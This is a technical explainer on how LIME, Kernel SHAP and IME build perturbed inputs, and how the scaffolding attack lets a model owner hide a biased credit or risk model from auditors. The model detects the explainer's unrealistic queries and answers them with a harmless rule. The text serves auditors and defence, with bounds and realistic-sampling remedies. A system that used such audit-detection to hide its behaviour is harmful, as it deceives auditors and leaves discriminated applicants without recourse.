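# Manipulation of perturbation-based explanations and the choice of perturbation distribution

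## How perturbation-based explanations work

Perturbation-based methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by sending the model altered copies of the input and recording how the output changes. They require no access to the model's code or parameters, so they suit auditors and regulators, who often have to judge a system from outside.

Suppose an auditor must find out whether a bank's credit model uses gender. Gender is the sensitive feature, the one the model should not use. The auditor can submit applications and see the decisions, but she cannot read the model, and the bank does not tell her what kind of model it is. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) treats this as the normal position of an auditor. She has a web form or a programming interface, and she sees final decisions without the probabilities behind them. She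 wants an attribution for each feature, a number that gives the feature's share in one applicant's result.

Changing one feature at a time can fail to show that a feature matters. Suppose a bank approves anyone who is a man or owns a home. A male homeowner would still be approved if only his gender were changed, because he owns a home, or if only his home ownership were changed, because he is a man. By this test neither feature matters, although the two together determine every decision the bank makes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, make the same point with the logical expression "1 OR 1" and conclude that an explainer has to change features in combination as well as individually.

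Altering features in combination requires many altered inputs, and someone has to choose the probability distribution that generates them. This is called the perturbation distribution. The three best-known methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and IME) use it at different points.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be roughly linear near one applicant. The explainer generates a few thousand altered versions of the application, queries the model on each, gives every result a weight that shrinks with distance from the original, and fits a linear model to the weighted results. The coefficient on gender is gender's attribution. Formally, the explanation of case $x$ is

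$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z\in\mathcal Z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the bank's model, $g$ is the linear stand-in, $z$ is an altered input, $z'$ is its simplified form, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of features in the explanation and choose them with the Lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero. They then estimate the weights by least squares. They explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered inputs.

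The perturbation distribution enters the procedure only through the set $\mathcal Z$. The explainer applies the proximity weight $\pi_x$ after querying the model, so the model still receives unrealistic inputs that the weight later discounts.

The 2016 paper describes the sampling for text, where the explainer deletes words, and for images, where it greys out patches. For tabular data, such as credit data, *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) explains that LIME rescales the numerical columns to mean zero and variance one and adds Gaussian noise to each feature independently. Because this noise ignores the relationships between columns, it can pair an age of twenty with twenty-five years in the same job.

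Descriptions of LIME for tabular data differ slightly. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) describe it as sampling from a global distribution rather than from around the explained case, and they question how local the results are. In one of their tests, the model's behaviour changes where the first feature crosses zero, but LIME gave that feature an attribution of the same size however far the case was from that point. Depending on the sampling her software uses, an auditor may therefore be wrong to read a LIME coefficient as "what would happen to applicants much like this one".

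### The Shapley value and hidden features

Kernel SHAP and IME both rest on a result from game theory. When several players jointly earn a sum, the Shapley value is a rule for dividing it among them. In an explanation the players are the features, and the sum to divide is the gap between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. Write $v(S)$ for the expected output when the explainer knows only the features in the set $S$ and the rest are hidden. With $n$ features in all, forming the set $N$, the share of feature $i$ is

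$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The value $\phi_i$ is the average change in the expected output when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one by one.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko set out as axioms. The shares add up to the total. Features with identical influence get equal shares, and a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero. If two games are added together, each feature's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two games.

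For the bank that approves men and homeowners, the calculation fits in a few lines. Take the male homeowner again, write 1 for approval, and let the four combinations of gender and home ownership be equally likely. With both features hidden, three combinations in four lead to approval, so $v(\varnothing)=3/4$. Once either feature is known the approval is certain, so $v$ equals 1 for gender alone, for home ownership alone and for both. Two features can arrive in two orders, and so

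$$\phi_{\text{gender}}=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\,(1-1)=\tfrac18$$

Home ownership also gets one eighth, and the two values add up to one quarter, the difference between this applicant's result and the average. The test that changed one feature at a time gave zero for both.

The three quarters, however, came from an assumption about the population. If $p$ is the share of women without a home among the inputs that fill in the hidden features, then $v(\varnothing)=1-p$ and each feature gets $p/2$. If those inputs come from a population where 2 percent are women without a home, gender's attribution drops from 0.125 to 0.01, even though the bank's model and the applicant are the same. Shapley's axioms determine how to divide the sum once $v$ is given, but not how to compute $v$, which depends on the perturbation distribution.

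There are two standard ways to fill a hidden feature. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues write both as an average of $f(x_S,X_{\bar S})$, where $x_S$ are the known values of the case and $X_{\bar S}$ are the values that stand in for the hidden ones. Marginal filling draws the stand-ins from their overall distribution $p(X_{\bar S})$, ignoring the known values. Conditional filling draws them from $p(X_{\bar S}\mid X_S=x_S)$, their distribution given the known values. Shapley values are called marginal or conditional according to which kind of filling they use throughout.

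An example with ten past applicants shows the difference: five men, four of whom own a home, and five women, one of whom does. The auditor wants to explain why the bank refused a woman without a home. When only her gender is known, marginal filling draws home ownership from all ten applicants, half of whom own a home, and gives an expected output of 0.5. Conditional filling draws only from the women and gives 0.2. Marginal filling presents the model with a female homeowner half of the time, although female homeowners are rare in the data. Such an input, which combines some values from the explained case with others from elsewhere, is called a hybrid input. If it would be very unlikely to occur in the real data, it is also an out-of-distribution input.

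In this example, each feature gets −0.3 under either filling, because gender and home ownership are interchangeable in both the rule and the ten rows. If the bank looked only at home ownership, marginal filling would give gender zero, while conditional filling would give it −0.15, because a woman in these data probably owns no home. People disagree about which answer an auditor should want.

### Kernel SHAP

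SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and Kernel SHAP is the version that works on any model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP values with the conditional expectation. They then assume that the features are independent of one another, which lets them replace the conditional expectation with the marginal one, which is far easier to compute. Features in credit data are not independent, so Kernel SHAP ordinarily computes the marginal Shapley value rather than the conditional one that the paper defines.

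The explainer picks sets of features to keep. For each set it takes the hidden values from a collection of reference rows, the background data, and averages the model's outputs over those rows. A weighted linear regression then recovers all the attributions together:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S}\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Bigl(\hat v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \hat v(S)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}f(x_S,d_{\bar S})$$

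$D$ is the background data, and $(x_S,d_{\bar S})$ is the hybrid input that keeps the applicant's values in $S$ and takes all others from the row $d$. The fraction in front is the Shapley kernel, which gives more weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly complete. With four features, a set of one or three has weight 1/4 and a set of two has weight 1/8. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so in practice the regression must reproduce the average output and the applicant's own output exactly.

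Lundberg and Lee prove that with this kernel and no complexity penalty, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. In the two-feature bank example, the infinite weights fix $\phi_0=3/4$ and make the two attributions add up to 1/4. Each of the two remaining sets has weight 1/2 and an error of $1/4-\phi_i$, so the sum of squares is smallest when both attributions are 1/8, which is the Shapley value of each feature. LIME's proximity weights are chosen heuristically, and its coefficients are generally not Shapley values.

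The perturbation distribution enters through $\hat v(S)$. It depends on the choice of feature sets and on the background rows, which the user chooses. Each feature set requires one query per background row, so users keep $D$ small, commonly by clustering the training data with k-means and keeping only the cluster centres. To illustrate this sampling on data about criminal defendants, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used 14 centres. They point out that a cluster centre need not be a valid row, and that a handful of centres poorly reflects how densely the data are concentrated in some regions. A Kernel SHAP query can therefore be unrealistic both because it combines two sources and because one of them, the cluster centre, does not describe a real person.

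### IME

IME (Interactions-based Method for Explanation) is the older of the two Shapley methods. It does without a regression. To estimate the attribution of gender, the explainer draws a random order of the features and a random row $w$. It builds two hybrid inputs. The first takes from the applicant every feature that precedes gender in the order, and gender as well; the second takes only the features that precede it. Everything else comes from $w$. The two inputs differ at most in gender, and the explainer records the difference between the model's two outputs. After $m$ repetitions the estimate is the mean:

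$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Bigl(f\bigl(x_{P_k\cup\{i\}},\,w^{(k)}\bigr)-f\bigl(x_{P_k},\,w^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $P_k$ holds the features that precede $i$ in the $k$-th order, and $w^{(k)}$ supplies all the values that do not come from $x$.

The perturbation distribution depends on how $w$ is drawn and on the random order, which determines which values come from the applicant and which from $w$. The 2010 version drew each value uniformly from its possible range, to avoid assuming which values matter. The later version, in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014), draws $w$ from a distribution $p$ in which the features are independent. In their experiments, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja draw $w$ from the training data. Its values then fit together because they belonged to one real person, and any odd combination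 comes from mixing them with the applicant's values. Some queries involve no mixing. When gender comes first in the random order, the second input is $w$ itself, and when gender comes last, the first input is the applicant herself. With seven features, one query in seven is therefore a genuine row.

Direct sampling requires many queries. The error of the estimate shrinks only with the square root of $m$, and the explainer must repeat the procedure for every feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that, in the worst case, about 65,000 draws per feature put 99 percent of the attributions within 0.01 of their true values. At two queries per draw, a credit table with 25 features would need more than three million queries for one applicant. Real models vary much less than the worst case, and in their tests on synthetic data about a thousand draws per feature gave a reasonably small error. The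 2014 version reduces the number of queries further by assigning additional draws to the features whose estimates are still the noisiest.

### Data sets and measures

Nearly all experiments on manipulating or defending these methods use the same three tabular datasets. The counts come from Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, who took them after removing missing values and before splitting categories into yes-or-no columns.

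| Data set | Rows | Features | Sensitive feature | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | 7 | race | high or low risk score |
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | 25 | gender | good or bad customer |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | 100 | share of white residents | high or low rate of violent crime |

COMPAS is a risk assessment that courts in some US states use to judge how likely a defendant is to offend again. The data come from Broward County, Florida, and 51.4 percent of the defendants are African American. In German Credit, the table closest to the auditor's problem, 69 percent of the applicants are men and 70 percent count as good customers. Unlike the other two, Communities and Crime has places as its rows. All its features are numbers, and many of them depend on one another, such as the shares of different groups in one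 population. Changing one of those shares alone produces a community that cannot exist.

In this literature, "robustness" can mean stability, where similar inputs get similar explanations, or resistance to deliberate manipulation, where the explainer still finds the bias after the model's owner has tried to hide it. Neither guarantees the other. If a model gives harmless outputs to every query an explainer sends, the explanations may be stable even though they are all wrong. An unmanipulated model with a jagged decision boundary can also produce erratic LIME coefficients. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues treat the two problems separately. They average the attributions of neighbouring cases to improve stability, and they change the reference rows to make manipulation harder.

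Experimenters can measure an explainer's resistance to manipulation because they build the deceptive model themselves and know which feature it uses. The usual test is a scaffolding attack, in which the model decides only by the sensitive feature on real inputs and gives harmless outputs on inputs it classifies as perturbations. A correct explanation of a decision on a real input therefore ranks the sensitive feature first. The top-1 rate is the share of explained cases in which that feature gets the largest attribution, regardless of sign. A lower rate means that the attack hid the feature more often.

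The measure records only whether a sensitive feature ranks first. A close second counts the same as last place, so a rate of zero does not show that the attributions of race or gender were small. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja set aside a tenth of each dataset for explanation, which leaves about 617 defendants, 200 communities and only 100 loan applicants. With 100 applicants and a rate near one half, sampling alone gives a standard error of about five percentage points, so a gap of that size between two methods on German Credit is little evidence of a real difference.

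## Why unrealistic perturbations can hide a model's bias

An auditor who relies on LIME, Kernel SHAP or IME assumes that the model applies the same rule to altered inputs as to real applicants' data. If the altered inputs look different from real ones, a model can detect them and apply a different rule.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, introduced this manipulation, the scaffolding attack. The later papers on defences define it by two cases. In a notation close to that of Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, the manipulated model $e$ is

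$$e(x)=\begin{cases} b(x) & \text{if the input looks real, } d(x)=1\\ h(x) & \text{if it looks like a perturbation, } d(x)=0\end{cases}$$

Here $b$ is the biased model that the owner wants to keep using, $h$ is a harmless model that ignores the sensitive feature, and $d$ is a recogniser that outputs 1 for inputs it classifies as real. Applicants get the outputs of $b$, while the explainer's perturbed inputs mostly get the outputs of $h$. The comparison with Dieselgate is apt because those cars ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

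The attack works only if the queries are recognisable, and they often are. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a dataset of house sizes and prices. To explain the valuation of a large house, SHAP hides its price and fills in prices from the background data, so many queries pair a large house with a very low price. For LIME, they projected COMPAS records and noisy copies of them onto the two directions in which the data vary most. The two groups were visibly separate, and a learning algorithm can use far more than two directions to tell them apart. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the recogniser's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on real inputs and its accuracy on perturbed ones. It reached 0.99 against LIME on all three standard datasets. Against SHAP, it reached 0.71 on German Credit, 0.82 on COMPAS and 0.85 on Communities and Crime.

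Recent papers call such out-of-distribution queries "off-manifold". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes the scaffolding attack, which leaves the explained person's data unchanged, from an older kind of manipulation that slightly alters the input to change a gradient-based explanation. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), drawing every hidden feature independently of all the others makes the problem worse than ordinary marginal filling does, but analysts in that study rated the independent variant the clearest to read.

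Perturbation-based explanations can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes a model that matches the truth perfectly on all real data. Its marginal Shapley values can still be badly misleading, because they also depend on its outputs for unrealistic inputs, which training never determined.

An auditor also cannot reliably check the explanation with a measure that relies on the same kind of query. One common score is calculated by changing the features that the explanation ranks highest and recording how much the output changes. If the model detects the changed inputs, its output varies with the harmless feature and the false explanation scores well. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that this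 score reproduces LIME or SHAP exactly under a suitable choice of perturbation.

### A worked example

Let $r$ stand for race and $u$ for an irrelevant feature. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The model outputs $r$ on inputs it classifies as real and $u$ on all others. For the person being explained, who has $r=1$ and $u=1$, the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so the two Shapley values must add up to the difference, 0.5, whatever the model outputs on queries that fix only one of the two features.

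| Perturbed queries recognised | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{r\})$ | $v(\{u\})$ | $v(\{r,u\})$ | Attribution of $r$ | Attribution of $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| half | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first row is the honest explanation. In the last row, revealing race changes nothing, because every query that could have shown its influence received an answer based on $u$. In general, if the model recognises a share $q$ of the queries, race gets $(1-q)/2$ and the irrelevant feature gets $q/2$. (With only these two features every combination is realistic. In a real table other columns would give the queries away, and the example simply takes $q$ as given.)

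The attribution of race falls steadily as $q$ grows, but race loses first place abruptly when $q$ passes one half. The top-1 rate reflects only this change in rank. An auditor who also checks the attribution values would still see 0.25 for race in the middle row, which is high for a feature that should have no influence.

### How accurate the recognition has to be

Experiments usually report the recogniser's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are perturbations, and recall is the share of perturbations that the recogniser flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

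$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If a set of inputs includes 100 perturbed ones, and a recogniser flags 100 inputs of which 75 are perturbed, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the original experiment on COMPAS before testing a combination of LIME and SHAP. They built manipulated models with recognisers of varying accuracy and checked how often race still ranked first. LIME worked until the recogniser's F1 score reached about 0.75, then failed sharply. SHAP began to fail gradually at about 0.5. Slack and colleagues had found thresholds of about 0.8 for LIME and 0.45 for SHAP, and only a very accurate recogniser hid race from SHAP completely. The agreement offers limited reassurance because the replication used mostly the original code and a single dataset.

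The thresholds also depend on how F1 behaves. If half of the test inputs are perturbed, a recogniser that flags inputs by tossing a coin has an F1 score of 0.5, so SHAP's decline starts at about the level of guessing. The worked example suggests why, since randomly flagging half the queries is enough to cut race's attribution from 0.5 to 0.25. But the coin also flags half of the real applicants, whom the model then judges by $u$, so the owner gives up half of the actual discrimination as well.

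Slack and colleagues measured how often the manipulated model agreed with the biased one on real held-out cases. Agreement was 100 percent in the attack on LIME. In the attack on SHAP, it was 91 percent on COMPAS, 80 percent on German Credit and 75 percent on Communities and Crime. Carmichael and Scheirer found a similar 83 percent on German Credit but at least 97 percent on Communities and Crime, so agreement varies between implementations. Agreement also somewhat overstates the attack's success, because the harmless rule sometimes gives the same answer as the biased one by chance. If it does so half the time, 91 percent agreement means that the biased rule decided only about 82 percent of the cases.

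SHAP's slower decline has to do with how it distributes credit. Its attributions must add up to the difference between the person's actual output and the average, a property called local accuracy. The actual output comes from the biased rule even when the model recognises every other query. Suppose the model recognises all perturbed queries for a person with $r=1$ and $u=0$ in a table with ten features. The harmless rule would have given this person 0, but the actual output is 1. That difference of 1 appears only when the last hidden feature is revealed, whichever feature that is, so the Shapley formula divides it equally, giving 0.1 to each feature. Race no longer ranks first but still gets 0.1, while $u$ gets $-0.5+0.1=-0.4$ and the other eight features get 0.1 each, although neither rule uses them.

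Credit spreads further when the harmless rule depends on two irrelevant features that matter only in combination. In the worked example, the two would share the 0.5 that $u$ received alone, and race would stay in first place until the model recognised two thirds of the queries. Consistent with this, Slack and colleagues displaced race from first place in SHAP's ranking for 84 percent of the COMPAS defendants with one irrelevant feature, but for only 67 percent with two. A top-1 rate therefore depends on the experimenters' choice of harmless rule as well as on the explainer.

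LIME has no such constraint. It fits a regression to thousands of points, and the fitted line need not pass through the point for the person being explained. For one COMPAS defendant, the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0.0 and its coefficient for the irrelevant feature from 0.0 to 0.42. Neither paper explains why LIME fails so abruptly. A plausible reason is that LIME adds the same kind of noise to every defendant's data, so the recognised share is similar for all defendants and passes the critical value for most of them at about the same time.

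Adjusting the explainer's settings did not weaken the attack. Slack and colleagues varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood about sixfold and replaced its distance measure, and the attack remained equally effective. With SHAP, using 5 or 15 cluster centres instead of the 10 that the model's builders had expected also made no difference, and a background of zeros made the attack stronger. These changes affect how the explainer weights the model's outputs or how many reference rows it has, but the queries stay as unrealistic as before.

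### Why realistic perturbations help

If perturbed inputs resembled real ones closely enough, the model could not treat the two differently. Total variation distance makes "closely enough" precise. For a distribution $P$ of real inputs and a distribution $Q$ of perturbed ones, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of inputs:

$$T=\max_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

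It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

The following derivation is this text's own and does not come from the cited papers. Let $A$ be the set of inputs to which the model gives its biased answers, and let $p=P(A)$ be the share of real inputs in that set. By the definition of $T$, the probabilities $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ differ by at most $T$. Hence

$$Q(A)\ \ge\ p-T$$

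A model that gives biased answers on a share $p$ of real inputs also gives them on at least $p-T$ of the perturbed ones. With $p=0.95$ and $T=0.2$, the model gives biased answers to at least 75 percent of the explainer's queries. This bound holds for any recogniser, even if the owner knows exactly how the auditor generates the queries. The owner could lower the 75 percent only by lowering $p$, which means discriminating against fewer real people.

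Realistic inputs do not stop a model from hiding its bias if it can recognize an audit by something other than the content of the input, such as a burst of requests or the account that sends them. Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the company does not know when an audit takes place, and they advise auditors to limit the rate of their queries.

An auditor also needs a value for $T$. As Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) set out in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, the best possible recogniser errs with probability $\tfrac12-\tfrac12T$ on an equal mixture of real and perturbed inputs. At $T=0.2$, it is right only 60 percent of the time. The accuracy of any actual recogniser therefore gives a lower bound on $T$. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) gives this bound as the sum of the accuracies on real and perturbed inputs minus 1, which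 equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

With the balanced accuracies that Carmichael and Scheirer measured, this bound puts $T$ at 0.98 or more for LIME. The guarantee then disappears, since 0.95 minus 0.98 is negative. For SHAP, the minimum $T$ is 0.42 on German Credit, 0.64 on COMPAS and 0.70 on Communities and Crime. Even on German Credit, if a model discriminates on 95 percent of real inputs, the guaranteed share of queries on which it also discriminates is at most 53 percent. Small samples add uncertainty. If a recogniser were right on 71 of 100 real applicants and 71 of 100 perturbed ones, the auditor could claim with 95 percent confidence only that $T$ exceeds about 0.31.

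However, the guarantee needs an upper bound on $T$, and a recogniser gives only a lower bound, because a better recogniser might separate real from perturbed inputs where the auditor's own fails. Tao and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true distance if the data follow certain standard distributions, such as the Gaussian, and the classifier is of a matching type. Credit tables, which mix categories and amounts, rarely meet these conditions. The estimate is also least accurate when the two distributions are close together, which is what a good defence tries to achieve. The guarantee therefore explains why realism helps, but an auditor can seldom use it to certify a particular set of perturbations.

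A related theorem in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) limits how much the Shapley attributions of two models can differ. With conditional filling, the difference is at most $2\sqrt n$ times the largest gap between the models' outputs on real inputs, where $n$ is the number of features. If the manipulated model and the openly biased one agree on all real inputs, their attributions are therefore identical and the attack fails to hide the bias. With marginal filling, the gap also includes inputs that never occur. If all outputs lie between 0 and 1, this gap can be as large as 1, and the limit for seven features is then 5.3, which is too high to rule out any difference in the attributions. The theorem assumes that the auditor knows the conditional distribution exactly, but in practice she has to estimate it.

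### Why the average does not protect each explanation

The 75 percent bound is an average over all the queries in an audit, so the harmless answers can be spread unevenly. Suppose an auditor explains the decisions on 100 applicants. If a quarter of the queries for each applicant received harmless answers, race would remain clearly visible in every explanation. But the bound also allows 75 applicants to receive only biased answers and the other 25 only harmless ones. For those 25, the worked example gives race an attribution of zero. They would probably be people with unusual combinations of features, because realistic variations are hardest to produce around them.

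Applying the bound to one person at a time does not solve this. The queries about a single applicant repeat her exact age and income many times, which a sample of the population would not do. The distance between those queries and the real data is therefore close to 1, even if each query is realistic on its own, so $p-T$ gives no useful minimum.

What matters for one explanation is the share of that person's own queries on which the manipulated and the openly biased model agree. Lin and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for each set $S$ of known features. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the two models agree on a share $Q_{x,S}$ of the queries for person $x$ and set $S$, it takes the form

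$$|v_e(S)-v_b(S)|\ \le\ 1-Q_{x,S}$$

In the middle row of the worked example, the models agree on three quarters of the queries in which only race is known, because they agree on the half that the model fails to recognise and, by chance, on half of the rest. The expected output is 0.75 and the honest value is 1, so the error of 0.25 is as large as the bound allows. An auditor cannot compute $Q_{x,S}$ because she does not have the openly biased model for comparison.

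The average does protect an audit that covers many people. If at most 25 percent of all answers are harmless and every applicant has the same number of queries, then at most half of the applicants can have harmless answers to half or more of their queries. Under the rule in the worked example, race would rank first for all the others. An auditor who explained 20 randomly chosen applicants would then have at most about a one in a million chance of missing the bias in all of them. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also note that a few undeceived cases are enough to raise the alarm. But an applicant who asks why the bank refused her has only one explanation, and race may not appear in it.

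## Drawing perturbations from real data

The simplest source of realistic queries is the table of real cases that the auditor already has. *RelShap* (2026) describes the available methods with a single formula in which only the distribution of the background rows changes. For a finite set of background rows $z_1,\dots,z_m$, each with a weight $k_j$, the formula becomes

$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_{j} k_j\, f\bigl(x_S,\,z_{j,\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_{j} k_j}$$

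If the background consists of sampled rows, Kernel SHAP weights them equally. An auditor can choose better rows, change the weights, or stop using hybrid inputs. The table lists the main options from least to most realistic.

| Source of the hidden values | What is real | What fails when data are sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster centres | possibly nothing, because a centre is an average | one centre stands for many unlike cases |
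| Whole rows | each background row, but often not the hybrid | a small sample gives different attributions on each draw |
| Rows near the explained case | each row, with hidden values close to the case's own | the nearest rows may still be far away |
| Rows that match the known features | each row and, approximately, the combination | no row matches once several features are known |
| Real neighbours alone | every input | no two neighbours differ in just one feature |

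### An example with six houses

Six houses measure 60, 80, 100, 200, 220 and 240 square metres, with prices proportional to size. To explain a model's output for the 220-square-metre house, an auditor hides its price by substituting prices from a background set. If the background is all six houses with equal weights, half of the hybrids combine 220 square metres with the price of a small house, which is at most about 45 percent of the actual price.

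Now let each house have the weight $\exp(-d^2/40^2)$, where $d$ is the difference in size from the explained house. The explained house has weight 1, and its neighbours at 200 and 240 square metres have 0.78 each. The house of 100 square metres has about 0.0001, and the two smaller ones have less. The share of small-house prices falls from 50 percent to about 0.005 percent. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and it gives harmless answers only to these mismatched inputs. By the bound from Lin and colleagues, the manipulation can then change $v(\text{size})$ by at most 0.00005, compared with 0.5 under equal weights.

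The remaining hybrids are still imperfect, with about 61 percent of the weight on inputs whose price is 9 percent too high or too low. Even these are recognisable in this example, because every real house has exactly the proportional price. In real data, houses of the same size sell at different prices, and a hybrid is hard to recognise if its price error is smaller than this natural variation. The weighting, here 40 square metres wide, should therefore be narrow enough that the hybrids' price errors do not greatly exceed that variation.

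Weighting also fails without warning where data are missing. For a house of 150 square metres, the nearest rows are 50 square metres away on either side. Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, the houses of 100 and 200 square metres still supply 80 percent of the average, and the explainer returns an attribution as usual. An auditor should record the sum of the weights with every explanation, because a low sum indicates that nearby data are scarce. The sum is 0.53 for this house, compared with 2.56 for the house of 220 square metres.

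### Cluster centres and whole rows

Even if software rounds each value of a cluster centre to one that occurs in the data, the combination of values may be impossible. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja add that the number of clusters in the data limits the size of such a background, and that the user has to choose this number.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a compressed background changes the explanations of unmanipulated models. They compared attributions from backgrounds of 100 rows with reference attributions from the full training data. On a table of 45,000 borrowers, attributions based on cluster centres were roughly three to eight times further from the reference than those based on randomly drawn rows. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the reference by more than a randomised baseline in 89 percent of comparisons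 for cluster centres and 6 percent for random rows.

Unlike random rows, cluster centres did have the advantage of giving nearly the same attributions on every run. For a neural network on the borrower data, two runs with different random rows disagreed about the top feature 42.9 percent of the time. Hwang and colleagues also tested a newer method called "compress then explain", which uses the kernel thinning algorithm to choose a background that closely represents the full data. It reduced the disagreement only to 32.0 percent. Random rows were much more stable on German Credit, where the same feature ranked first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs.

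These results support using real rows rather than centres, provided that the auditor repeats the explanation with several samples. Repetition takes a lot of computation. With 1,024 feature sets and 100 rows, one explanation takes about 100,000 queries, and Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers once each.

Using real rows does not by itself prevent the manipulation. In the house example, all six background rows are genuine, yet half of the hybrids are absurd. IME also draws whole rows, and its measured robustness is higher than standard SHAP's, but it too mixes the rows' values with the applicant's. If the audited firm chooses the rows, it can also use that choice to deceive.

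### Rows near the explained case

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which keeps the hybrids of Kernel SHAP but gives more weight to background rows that resemble the explained case. The weight of row $z_j$ for a feature set $S$ is

$$k_j=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{\bar S}-z_{j,\bar S}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. The distance covers the hidden features only. A row counts heavily if the values it supplies are close to the ones they replace, so every influential hybrid lies close to the explained case. In one illustration, the data form a ring and ordinary hybrids land in the empty middle. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the hybrids stay close to the ring.

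LIME also gives less weight to distant inputs, but it adds noise to each column independently, which can break the relationships between columns even in the nearest inputs. Neighbourhood SHAP takes its replacement values from real rows, and with a small bandwidth these values differ little from the applicant's own.

A very large bandwidth gives all rows equal weight, which is the same as ordinary Kernel SHAP. As the bandwidth approaches zero, the stand-in values approach the applicant's own and all attributions shrink to zero. Small bandwidths also make the estimates noisier where data are sparse, because a few rows then determine the average. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest an adaptive rule, for example choosing the bandwidth so that the closest 25 percent of rows carry no more than 75 percent of the weight. They also recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which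 requires no additional queries because the same model outputs can be reweighted.

The drawback of locality is that it changes the comparison. Neighbourhood SHAP divides the gap between the applicant's output and the average for similar cases among the features, whereas SHAP uses the average for everyone. In a model of daily bicycle rentals, SHAP gave a very warm day's temperature a positive attribution because rentals generally rise with temperature. Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one because rentals fall slightly with temperature among very warm days.

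This comparison can make a sensitive feature look unimportant. Suppose a model uses only race, coded 0 or 1, and both values are equally common and independent of the other features. With a bandwidth of 0.5, a row with the other race gets at most $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, times the weight of an otherwise identical row with the same race. For someone with $r=1$, the attribution of race is about 0.018, whereas the global average gives 0.5. Race still ranks first, because the model uses no other feature, but an auditor who looked only at the attribution's size could dismiss it. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues advise rescaling the attributions before comparing them with SHAP, for example by dividing each by the sum of their absolute values.

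Carmichael and Scheirer question whether Neighbourhood SHAP keeps the properties of SHAP and how good its explanations are. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues state that all the Shapley axioms still hold. The axioms do hold for the modified $v$, but a feature the model ignores can still get a nonzero value. Suppose a model outputs the size of a house and ignores its price, and price is measured in units that make it numerically equal to size. For a house of 240 square metres and a bandwidth of 40, SHAP gives size 90 and price 0, while Neighbourhood SHAP gives size about 12 and price about −2. Price gets a nonzero value because revealing it removes it from the distance, which changes the weights of the rows that supply the size.

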